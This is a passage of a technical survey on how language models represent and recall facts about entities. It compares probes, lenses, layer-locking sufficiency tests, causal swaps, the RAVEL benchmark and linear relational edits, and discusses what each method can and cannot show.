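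Their main score, F1, is high when mentions of one entity lie close to a shared center and mentions of other entities lie elsewhere. The table gives the area under the curve of F1 across difficulty levels for Llama 2 7B.

| Problem | Layer 0 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One name, several entities | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| One entity, several names | 0.30 | 0.81 |

For entities with several names, the score was lower again at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with the separation.

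A linear probe trained to name the entity reached an F1 of about 0.9. Like the clustering scores, it peaked at around 0.2 of the network's depth, or layers 6 to 8 in Llama 2 7B. Sakata and colleagues describe this as matching the space and time probes, but those kept improving until about halfway through the network. A plausible reason is that a model can distinguish which Georgia a sentence is about well before a probe can fully read its location. The two studies differ in prompts, data and scoring, so a firm comparison would need both curves for the same names.

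The scores also depend on a step that reduces each vector to 20 numbers. Sakata and colleagues needed this step because even random vectors look well separated when they have thousands of dimensions. However, the reduction uses the entity labels to choose the directions that separate entities best, while the random vectors were generated with 20 numbers and never reduced. Reducing full-length random vectors in the same way would be a stricter control. This difference in treatment affects the height of the curve more than its shape, because every layer's vectors went through the same reduction.

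In a further test, Sakata and colleagues inserted a vector for a place such as San Diego into a prompt that asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities the vector referred to. Accuracy was highest with vectors from layer 4, at about 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correlation between an entity's separation score and the model's accuracy on that entity was only 0.18, so well-separated vectors were just slightly easier for the model to identify.

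### Attributes of chemical elements

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, plotted curves for five numerical attributes of the first 50 chemical elements, including atomic number and group (the element's column in the periodic table). They put each element into 11 templates, which gave 550 prompts per attribute, and fitted linear regressions at every layer of several Llama models. They read the last token of each prompt, such as "is" in "The atomic number of Mg is", so their curves describe the position where the model predicts its answer rather than the subject representation.

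R² was high in both the middle and the last layers. Up to the middle layers, a probe could predict an element's group about equally well from prompts about its group and from prompts about its atomic number, so the vector carried the group even when the prompt was about a different attribute. The group became harder to read from the atomic-number prompts in the later layers, where R² fell sharply.

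Questions had a similar effect. Late in the network, R² for the group was lower after a question than after an unfinished statement, and the difference was larger in smaller models. The likely next word is "The" after a question and the number itself after an unfinished statement.

Fivefold cross-validation needs to split the prompts by entity, because with random folds, each test prompt about magnesium would have an average of 8 of the other 10 magnesium prompts in its training set.

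A plateau can also occur because the probe's score is already near its maximum, so the probe can register almost no further improvement. For example, when Lei and Cooper fitted a regression to approximate last-layer vectors for the numbers 1 to 50, R² was 0.98.

They then tested whether the elements lie along a spiral by computing where a missing element should be and inserting that vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B. The predicted atomic number was within 2 of the right one in 72 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for a straight line and 10 percent when they shuffled the atomic numbers. But the spiral also reached 48 percent with a prompt about plain numbers, so much of its success may come from how the model represents numbers in general.

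### Why methods give different shapes

Two methods can produce different curves for the same model because they respond to different properties of the same vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that in GPT-J, Patchscopes consistently beat a trained probe in early layers and did worse almost only in late ones. Three explanations of this kind come up repeatedly.

An attributes rate can rise in late layers because the output matrix fits late-layer vectors better. To check for this, one can recompute the rate on the same subjects and word banks with a lens that corrects for drift across layers. If the rise moves to earlier layers, the projection caused the delay. For the original curve, Geva and colleagues instead compared token positions within each layer.

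Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a related test on next-word predictions in four models. They inserted each vector into a prompt that has the model repeat a token, and compared the result with the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens. From layer 10 upwards, the insertion method recovered the model's final prediction more often than either lens, with gains of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. The middle layers therefore held information that the projections missed, although the layers after the insertion may have contributed to the recovered predictions. Similarly, Lei and Cooper could decode atomic numbers from the middle layers with probes, but in Llama 3 8B the token "12" entered the top 50 for magnesium only in much later layers.

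A probe can level off early because its training supplies part of the answer. Suppose a model's vectors encode only which country a place is in. A linear probe can still turn this into a latitude:

predicted latitude = Σ (latitude of country c) × (strength of "in country c" in the vector)

If a probe simply learned each country's latitude, its curve would level off once the country was readable, even if the model did not represent space. Holding out whole countries from the probe's training data tests this, because the probe cannot learn the latitude of a country it has never seen. When Gurnee and Tegmark ran this check for world places in the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than random. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents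 space, while the probe memorizes the conversion to latitude and longitude.

They report one held-out error per model and dataset. Plotting this error for every layer would show whether the plateau comes from the model or from training the probe. If the held-out error keeps falling after ordinary R² has leveled off, the early plateau came from the probe's training. Taking the probe's directions from the model also rules out training as the cause. Nanda and colleagues did this with an attention head in Pythia 2.8B, and their accuracy for athletes' sports had largely leveled off by layer 8, so an early plateau can occur without training a probe.

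A linear map can become less faithful in later layers. In GPT-J, the map from athletes to their sports worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, and then its faithfulness dropped steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the model replaces information about the subject with information about the next word. They tested this by removing the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name. Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

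This result fits the explanation, but the design partly guarantees it. Without the relation words, the subject's vector after the last layer is the vector the model uses to predict the sport, so the map agrees with the model automatically. With the relation words, the subject's vector after the last layer can no longer affect the end of the prompt, so the Jacobian is zero and the map returns the same constant for every athlete. Faithfulness therefore has to fall by the last layer, even if the vector still carries the sport.

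A probe trained on late subject vectors would show whether the sport has become unreadable, at least linearly, or whether the vector still carries it but the remaining layers no longer use it. The plateau in Gurnee and Tegmark's curves suggests that some attributes stay readable at the end of a name. The fading that Lei and Cooper found occurred at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce an answer.

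### Three curves for one attribute

Suppose the researcher with the 400 athletes adds two more curves. The first is the share of the top 50 tokens found in a bank of words about the athlete's sport, minus the share found in an equally large bank for another sport. The second is the faithfulness of a linear map for "plays the sport of". The map's constant term alone scores 25 percent. These figures are also invented.

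| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 34 | 62 | 84 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 89 |
| Sport words, own minus other (points) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 31 |
| Linear map, faithfulness (%) | 27 | 45 | 70 | 78 | 79 | 61 | 34 | 26 |

With q at 50 percent, the onset is layer 6 for the probe (measured from the name-only score), layer 8 for the map and layer 20 for the sport words. The model very likely identifies the sport in the first half of the network, because by layer 8 both the probe and the map, which approximates the model's own later computation, can get the sport from the vector. Reporting only the onset for the sport words would suggest that this happens more than halfway through the network.

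In the late layers, the vector still carries the sport, since the probe scores 89 percent at layer 28. But the map's score has fallen almost to that of its constant, which suggests that little information still flows from this position to the answer. The sport words are most prominent where the map is weakest, so the layer where they peak would be a poor choice for an edit.

Sport words may increase between layers 8 and 28 because later layers add words related to the sport, or because they change the form of what is already there so that the output matrix can decode it. Applying a Jacobian lens to the same athletes and word banks would help distinguish these explanations. The probe's 12-point lead over the name-only classifier at layer 4 could still come from better guesses based on the name. Testing whether the model's answer depends on the vector at layer 12 would require an intervention,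 since none of the three curves measures this.

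## Finding the layer at which the subject representation suffices

Researchers can use the rest of the model to decode the subject's vectors, instead of supplying a probe, lens or fitted map. They stop updating those vectors after a chosen layer, let everything else run as usual, and check whether the model still gives its original answer. The sufficiency layer is the earliest layer at which it does. Finding this layer requires no labels, word bank or training, but each result applies to a single prompt.

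### Earlier interventions

Meng and colleagues studied a closely related question in 2022. They added noise to the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL, which lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single vectors from a run without noise. Restoring the vector at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. In a second version, they also kept the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The early vectors therefore still needed MLP processing that was mostly complete in the later ones.

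In 2023, Geva and colleagues tested at which layers information leaves the subject. They blocked the final position's attention to the subject by setting the subject's attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. They did this in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

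Part of the 60 percent loss is unrelated to the subject. Many prompts begin with the subject, and blocking attention to the first token of a prompt lowers the probability whatever that token is. When the first token stayed visible, the largest loss was 40 percent.

The pattern also appears in other models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) located the transfer in layers 10 to 20 of a model with roughly 30 layers, for both English and non-English prompts. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar drop in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. But blocking shows when the final position reads the subject, not when the subject vector is ready, which could be many layers earlier.

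Geva and colleagues also counted extraction events, which are layers where multiplying the attention update at the final position by the output matrix gives the model's eventual answer as the top token. At least one event occurred for 68.2 percent of queries in GPT-2 and 76.7 percent in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the GPT-2 figure to 30.2 percent. When the final position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the figure was 44.4 percent, so these two positions supply much, but not all, of the information used in extraction.

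They then fed subject vectors from the embeddings and from layers 1, 5, 10 and 20 to the attention sublayers of later layers. Using early vectors reduced the extraction rate by up to 50 percent, which shows that extraction depends on the processing in between. But the test cannot identify a layer for every fact, because nearly a third of GPT-2's queries have no extraction event even in a normal run.

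### What an average rank of 999.5 means

In the extraction events Geva and colleagues counted, the answer ranked first in the attention update but 999.5th on average in the subject representation, so the heads do more than copy the subject vector's top word. An attributes rate based on the top 50 tokens can therefore miss the layer where a vector becomes good enough for the model to answer "German".

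A few very bad ranks can dominate the average, so it does not show that most answers fall outside the top 50. If 90 percent of answers ranked 20th and the other 10 percent ranked 9,800th, the average would be 998. The median rank, or the share of answers in the top 50, would be more informative.

### Locking the subject's vectors

Hochman and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement for individual facts. Their lock operation copies the subject's vectors from one layer to all later layers:

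lock at layer ℓ: x(ℓ+k) ← x(ℓ) for every k > 0

sufficiency layer = smallest ℓ at which the locked run gives the original answer

The lock applies to every token of the name, so strictly it measures the name as a whole and not only the last-subject position. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally, confirm that the answer is "German", and save the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after every layer.
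2. Run it again with the name's embeddings in place of its vectors at all layers. The other positions run normally and can attend to the name, but the name itself gets no processing.
3. Repeat with the vectors from each successive layer. When the lock comes too early, the model continues with a generic word such as "The".
4. Stop at the first layer that yields "German". In the published example, this is layer 9.

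Hochman and colleagues measured the sufficiency layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, using only facts that the model got right and whose answers were one token long. The average was 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although a few facts needed layer 15 or even 20. If layers are numbered from 0, as the paper's averages imply, the subject representation suffices after an average of about 5.6 of Llama's 32 layers and 9.0 of Qwen's 36.

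Some of these early layers may reflect guesses. The filter kept every correct answer, including those the model could infer from the sound of a name, which probably takes less processing than recalling a fact about a person. Averaging memorized facts and likely guesses separately would show how much guessing affects the results.

The definition also takes the first layer at which locking succeeds, but locking at the next layer may fail. A stricter definition would require locking to succeed at every later layer too. Recording the answer's probability would help distinguish marginal successes from clear ones.

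Replacing the vector at a single layer, as Agarwal did, tests whether later layers still read from the subject's position. The replacement works even in the earliest layers, because the remaining layers process it. In Llama 3 8B, the effect disappeared around layers 20 to 22. Together, the two experiments suggest that these closely related Llama models often finish the necessary processing of a subject by about layer 5 but still read from its position until about layer 20.

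### Searching for a minimal set of layers

A sufficiency layer of 9 does not mean that the name needs all the layers up to 9. To find out which ones it needs, Hochman and colleagues used a second prompt with a different answer. The second subject has the same type and the same number of tokens, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The search builds a path of layers:

1. Feed Merkel's embeddings directly into a higher layer, and give the skipped layers the vectors from the Gates prompt. Any information that later positions read from the skipped layers is then about Gates.
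2. Choose the highest layer for which the model still answers "German". Jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 works.
3. Take the output of layer 4 and again jump as far as possible, which leads to layer 8.
4. Continue until locking the output of the last chosen layer gives "German".

To find an alternative path, the search runs again without the sufficiency layer as an upper limit, so it can jump much further. The table gives averages, and the number of steps includes the embedding.

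| Measure | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps in path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Looking up most facts takes several layers. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the main paths skip at least one layer. In Llama, only 33.1 percent do, and the average path uses 4.9 of the 5.6 layers available, so Llama's paths are better described as nearly unbroken runs of early layers.

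The search found an alternative path for 80.1 percent of facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. For about a third of prompts in each model, it could also combine the start of a main path with the end of an alternative one. These figures probably understate the redundancy, because the search follows one sequence of jumps and never tries most combinations. The search may also miss shorter paths for the same reason, so a path is minimal only in the sense that the search found no layer to remove from it.

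The depth of the alternative paths is less informative, because a search that always takes the longest jump favors deep layers and the result also depends on what the skipped layers receive. In a rerun, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the most recent Merkel vector instead of the Gates one. Path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama, and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information about Gates had made the model compute the answer earlier.

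Differences between relations were inconsistent. Continents sometimes needed fewer layers than company headquarters, but the two models ranked the relations differently.

### Whether the final vector is enough by itself

Locking at layer 9 leaves layers 0 to 8 untouched, so later positions can also collect information about Merkel from those layers. The model might therefore need more than the vector at the sufficiency layer. Hochman and colleagues checked this with four interventions on the main paths. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model no longer gave the right answer.

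| Vectors at the subject's position | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then the other subject's vectors after the sufficiency layer | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Other subject's vectors first, then the sufficient vector | 44.5 | 56.1 |
| Sufficient vector everywhere except in skipped layers | 34.5 | 53.2 |
| Sufficient vector at every layer | 37.0 | 62.7 |

The first row shows that the model still needs the subject's position after the sufficiency layer, even though it needs no further processing there. The second row shows that the sufficient vector alone gives the right answer for 55.5 percent of facts in Llama and 43.9 percent in Qwen.

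Some of these failures may occur because later positions receive conflicting information, first about Gates and then about Merkel. The test in the last row removes this conflict, but Llama still fails on 37 percent of facts and Qwen on 63 percent. That test also has a weakness, because it gives the first layers a vector that normally appears only after several rounds of processing.

Hochman and colleagues also tested what each layer on a path contributes by giving it the other subject's input but restoring its correct output at the subject. If the model still answered correctly, the layer was needed only to transform the subject's own vector. In 50.1 percent of Llama's main paths and 63.8 percent of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to send correct information to later positions. About 15 percent of all paths required this as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have looked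 up the fact. Perhaps layer 0 copies parts of the name to later positions, where some of the lookup then happens, but nobody has tested this.

"Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given what later positions have already read. A study of the last-subject vector itself should report the injection test in the second row as well as the lock.

Sufficiency also doesn't guarantee that other methods can read the vector. Along each path, Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for a layer whose last-subject vector made the model write out the subject's full name. They found one in only 12.9 percent of Llama's main paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen's. Morand and colleagues used a trained prompt to recover up to 65 percent of names from such vectors in other models, with the best results from middle layers. The low Patchscopes rates may therefore come from the fixed prompt or from how early the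 paths end.

### A sufficient layer need not store the fact

Suppose layer 2 writes "German politician" into Merkel's vector and layer 6 changes it into a form that later attention heads can read. The sufficiency layer is then 6, although layer 2 supplied the fact. Or suppose the vector never contains her language, and an upper layer at the end of the prompt infers "German" from "politician in Berlin". The lock would then succeed as soon as the vector contained Berlin.

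Attention heads can also supply part of the fact. Geva and colleagues searched the weights of individual heads for links between a subject's tokens and the answer, and found a matching head for 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". For a fact like this, the subject's vector may only have to identify the product, and the head can supply the company.

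Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give a reason for caution about choosing the sufficiency layer when editing a fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, they measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored MLP outputs around each layer, and how well an edit to that layer's MLP weights replaced the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

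Edits succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at nearly every layer tested, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a step the computation must pass through, wherever the knowledge is. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which editing one layer causes excessive attention that suppresses the other routes to the old fact without erasing them. Neither paper compared sufficiency layers with editing success fact by fact, which would be the direct test.

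### Locked vectors are unusual inputs

In a run locked at layer 4, layer 20 receives a vector that only the first few layers have processed, instead of the usual 20. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of a model's vectors drift from layer to layer, so later attention heads may be unable to use the locked vector. Normalization corrects differences in length but not in direction. A failed lock can therefore mean that the information is missing or that it is in the wrong form for later layers. If the form is the problem, the estimated sufficiency layer will be too late.

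Unusual inputs can also produce misleading successes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions create vectors outside a model's normal range. For example, if a model's vectors all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the origin. Such a vector is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on normal text, and the output may still match the researcher's hypothesis.

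Grant and colleagues did not test the lock, which copies whole vectors that the model produced and is unusual only in where it puts them. One possible check is to compute the average difference between layer-4 and layer-20 vectors over many other subjects, and add it to Merkel's layer-4 vector before inserting that vector at layer 20. If the sufficiency layer then moves much earlier, the original failures came largely from the mismatch between layers.

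### Removing one layer may show nothing

Removing one layer's update at a time to see which removals change the answer is unreliable when layers are redundant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with two components, A and B. If either one is enough to produce the answer, damaging only one has no effect, and when both are damaged, restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both, damaging either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

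Real models have such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for this, but removing them reduced the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A backup that is inactive in a normal run looks irrelevant if the researcher removes only one component at a time.

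That task involves copying a name from the prompt rather than recalling a fact, but one result on subjects may have a similar cause. In Qwen-based models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that restoring early attention outputs at the subject recovered much of the answer's probability, but replacing those outputs with damaged ones barely reduced that probability. The paper attributes the small reduction to the replacement method not fully suppressing attention, but a backup route would produce the same pattern.

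Gong and colleagues find backup components by measuring how much each component matters before and after removing the main ones, and looking for the largest increase. Nobody has yet applied this method to the layers that process a subject. The experiment would remove the updates on Merkel's main path and then test each remaining layer, which could show whether the layers on her alternative path take over on their own.

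## Testing whether a decoded attribute drives the answer

Locking the subject's vectors shows the layer at which they are good enough for the model to answer, but not which of the many attributes in each vector the answer depends on. Suppose a probe predicts nationality from the subject's layer 12 vector with 90 percent accuracy, and the model correctly completes "Daniel Ceccaldi is a citizen of" with "France". The model may have used the signal the probe found, another signal in the same vector, or information already copied from the name to later positions. To distinguish these, a researcher changes only the part of the vector that the probe reads and checks whether the answer changes to match.

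### Remove, swap or add

Let h be the subject representation and v a direction of length 1, such as the rescaled difference between a linear probe's weights for "French" and "Italian". The product v·h is a single number, the vector's position along that direction. There are three standard ways to change it:

remove: h_new = h − (v·h) v

swap: h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

add: h_new = h + αv

Here h′ is the representation of another subject, and α is a strength the researcher chooses. All three change h only along v. An attribute with many values needs several perpendicular directions, which form the rows of a matrix V. VᵀVh then replaces (v·h)v.

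Suppose v·h is 2 for a French actor and −1.5 for an Italian one. Removal changes the French actor's value to 0, and a swap changes it to −1.5. Adding v with α = −3.5 has the same effect as the swap. But zero is not always neutral. If v·h averages 1 across people, 0 is on the Italian side, so it is better to set v·h to the average.

Each test can produce evidence against use:

- **Removal:** the model still answers "France" about as often as it does after the removal of a random direction. This counts only if a new probe, trained on the altered vectors, can no longer recover nationality. Otherwise the removal was incomplete.
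- **Swap:** the answer stays "France", although replacing the whole vector at the same layer changes it to "Italy". If replacing the whole vector fails too, the layer is too late for the test.
- **Addition:** the answer does not move towards "Italy" for any α that keeps v·h within the range found in real people, or a random direction of the same length moves it just as much.

A swap is usually the most informative of the three because we can predict which wrong answer it should produce. Many kinds of damage could make "France" less likely, but few would produce "Italy" when the second subject is Italian and "Japan" when it is Japanese.

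### When the probe supplies the wrong direction

These tests can fail even if the model uses the attribute, because the probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses. A probe learns to separate the labels, which it may do partly by cancelling noise. Suppose each vector has two numbers, (a + n, n), where a is 1 for French people and −1 for Italians, and n is unrelated noise. The best probe recovers a perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2.

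Swapping a French person's position along this direction for an Italian's changes the vector from (1 + n, n) to (n, n + 1). The first number should have fallen by 2 but falls by only 1, and the second changes although it has nothing to do with nationality. If the model uses only the first number, the swap moves the person halfway from French to Italian. The right direction would have been (2, 0), the difference between the average French and Italian vectors. A failed swap is therefore worth repeating with this difference before concluding that the model ignores the attribute.

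### RAVEL

A swap that makes the model place Paris in Japan might also replace nearly everything else the model represents about Paris. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that also checks which other attributes change. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. The attributes for each city are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

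To test whether a method has isolated the country, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city", and save the vector at the last token of "Tokyo" after a chosen layer.
2. Run a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and replace the country part of its vector with the one from Tokyo. The answer should change to "Japan".
3. Make the same replacement in prompts that ask for the continent and language of Paris. The answers should still be "Europe" and "French".

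The replacement is the swap from above, with several directions at once:

h_new = (I − VᵀV)h + VᵀVh′

Two scores describe the result, and a third combines them:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the second entity's value

Iso = share of prompts about the other attributes whose answer stays correct for the first entity, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

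RAVEL has one test set with entities that were not in the method's training data and another with entities from the training data in new prompts. Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama 2 7B, using entities and prompts for which the model nearly always answered correctly (97.1 percent of the time for cities).

The methods they compared differ mainly in how they choose what to swap. The probe-based method looks for the directions whose removal does most harm to a linear classifier. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned features, here from a set of 16,384, and a classifier then picks out the features that predict the attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns V from the swaps themselves, by minimizing

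loss = −log p(second entity's value | prompt with the swap)

Multi-task DAS (MDAS) adds a loss for every other attribute whose answer should stay the same. Binary masking also has versions with and without these extra losses, but it selects individual numbers in the vector instead of directions. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompts |
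|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe-based directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Binary mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores overstate how well the methods work, because a swap that did nothing would still have a Disentangle score of about 48. Llama 2 answers about 95 percent of the prompts correctly without any intervention, so such a swap would have an Iso of about 95 and a Cause near 0. The sparse autoencoder and the probe-based directions did little better than leaving the vector unchanged. For the past tense of unfamiliar verbs, even MDAS came close to doing nothing, with an Iso of 88.4 and a Cause of 1.2.

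The separate scores are more useful. For the country of unfamiliar cities, they were as follows:

| Method | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-based directions | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Binary mask, multi-task | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 |

DAS was the best at changing the country, succeeding in 84 percent of cases, but it left only 30.1 percent of the answers about other attributes unchanged. MDAS scored 18 points lower on Cause but 53 points higher on Iso. The 84 percent figure alone shows that the answer depends on something in the directions DAS swapped, but not that those directions encode the country in particular. Using more directions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so researchers should also report how many directions a swap used.

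### Attributes that change together

Some attributes are harder to separate than others. When DAS swapped the continent, the time zone also changed in 62 percent of cases, partly because the time zone answers are names such as "Europe/Moscow" that begin with the continent. All five methods that Huang and colleagues trained with labels or swaps also had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude.

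A low Iso score can have two explanations. If a swap from Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Japan and also give Japanese as its language, the swapped directions may have carried Tokyo's language along with its country. Or they may have carried only the country, and the model inferred the language from it. RAVEL counts both cases as failures, although the inference in the second would be sensible.

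Cities where people speak a different language from most of their country could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a researcher moves the country part of Montreal's vector into Tokyo's. If the model then answers "French" for Tokyo's language, the moved part probably carried Montreal's own language. If it answers "English", the model probably inferred the language from Canada.

Separating attributes also takes more layers than decoding them. At layer 7 of 32, a linear probe correctly predicted the country of 78 percent of unfamiliar cities. MDAS could change the country fairly reliably from layer 8, but Iso was only about 0.5 there. Iso reached 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score was highest. Someone who wants to change a city's country without changing its language would therefore choose a much later layer than the probe's accuracy suggests.

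### Decodable attributes that hardly move the answer

For Nobel laureates, Huang and colleagues ran the probes and the swaps at the same layer, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe and the Cause score of the probe-based swap, both in percent.

| Attribute | Probe, new names | Swap, new names | Probe, known names | Swap, known names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
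| Gender | 93 | 71.0 | 100 | 61.0 |
| Field | 82 | 54.0 | 100 | 67.3 |
| Country of birth | 63 | 8.7 | 100 | 67.3 |
| Award year | 8 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Birth year | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.8 |

A probe correctly identified the country of birth for 63 percent of unfamiliar laureates, but swapping the probe-based directions changed the model's answer in only 8.7 percent of cases. The vector did contain information the model uses to answer, because swapping principal components, which replaced much more of the vector, changed the country in 70 percent of cases, though it preserved only 22 percent of the other answers. The 8.7 percent result is therefore evidence that the model hardly relies on the probe-based directions, not that it ignores the laureate's country at this position. Swapping the directions found by MDAS changed more answers, but still only 28 percent.

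The 8.7 percent may also understate what the probe-based method can do, because Huang and colleagues chose the number of directions by the combined score, which can favor a swap that changes little.

The entity-level split matters here too, as the birth-year results show. The probe decoded birth years perfectly for laureates in its training set, but swapping the probe-based directions for those same laureates almost never changed the model's answer.

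### RAVEL on newer models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended RAVEL to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *MIB*, a broader benchmark of interpretability methods. They tested swaps of a city's country, continent and language, using only the prompts each model had answered correctly (70.5 percent for Gemma and 66.5 percent for Llama). They scored the share of swaps after which the model gave the expected answer. After a country swap, for example, the model should give the new country but the original language.

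In one version of the test, half the prompts asked about the country and half about the other two attributes. Replacing the whole vector would score about 50 percent even if it worked perfectly, because it would change all three attributes. DAS did much better in Gemma, with high scores in layers 18 and 19 of 26.

In a harder version of the test, the second city's vector came from an ordinary Wikipedia sentence. This reduces lucky matches, which can occur when the second prompt also asks for an attribute. Replacing the whole vector scored around 50 percent or less at every layer. DAS still isolated some of the country information in the middle layers at the city's last token, but less cleanly than before. Country was the hardest of the three attributes for all five methods. Across the tasks in *MIB*, DAS was the best method for locating a concept, and sparse autoencoder features were no better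 than the individual numbers in the vector.

*SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders. It trains a mask that decides which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and averages the same two scores. This is a fairer test of autoencoders than the original, in which a classifier picked the features that best predicted the attribute. Those features may not be the ones that change the answer, as the laureates example shows. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses MDAS, applying it to Llama 3.1 8B to separate a city's language from the other five attributes.

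### Editing the answer through a fitted map

A linear relational embedding gives another way to choose the direction of a change. Its matrix W describes how a change in the subject affects the answer, so its inverse shows which change in the subject would produce a different answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, Hernandez and colleagues ran the same prompt for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and saved the final vector o′. With o as the final vector for Davis, the edit is

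s_new = s + W†(o′ − o)

The constant b drops out because it is the same for both people. W† is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of W. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.05), where the 0.05 is noise. The exact inverse would change the subject by (0.5, 5), which is mostly noise. Dropping the weak direction gives (0.5, 0). In GPT-J, edits worked better as the number of directions rose to 256 and worse beyond that.

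An edit counted as a success if the new answer became the model's top prediction. The success rate averaged 81 percent over all relations, compared with an average faithfulness of 59 percent. The success rate was 94 percent for capitals and 90 percent for sports, but only 55 to 58 percent for occupations, depending on the wording.

Edits probably succeed more often because the task is easier. To be faithful, the map has to replace all the later layers and still get the exact answer. An edit only has to move the subject's vector far enough in the right direction, and the model's own later layers then compute the answer. Across relations, faithfulness and edit success had a correlation of 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions to suit the edits.

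Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the edit worked just by planting the word "guitar" at the subject's position. They replaced Davis's vector with o′ or with the output matrix's row for "guitar", and both gave different results from the edit. Replacing Davis's vector with Stevens's gave results close to the edit's at every layer they tried. This is good evidence that the edit encodes the change in a form the model normally uses.

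All of these replacements became less effective in deeper layers, where information about the trumpet could already have reached later positions. A failed edit at layer 20 therefore does not show that the model never used the vector.

The edited model still wrote fluently. For example, it wrote that Siri was created by Google and had become a huge success within Google Maps. But the experiment has no equivalent of RAVEL's Iso score, and Hernandez and colleagues did not measure whether Miles Davis kept his birthplace or native language. The edit aims to make his vector resemble that of Cat Stevens, so it could also transfer other facts about Stevens.

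### Attributes that nobody asked for

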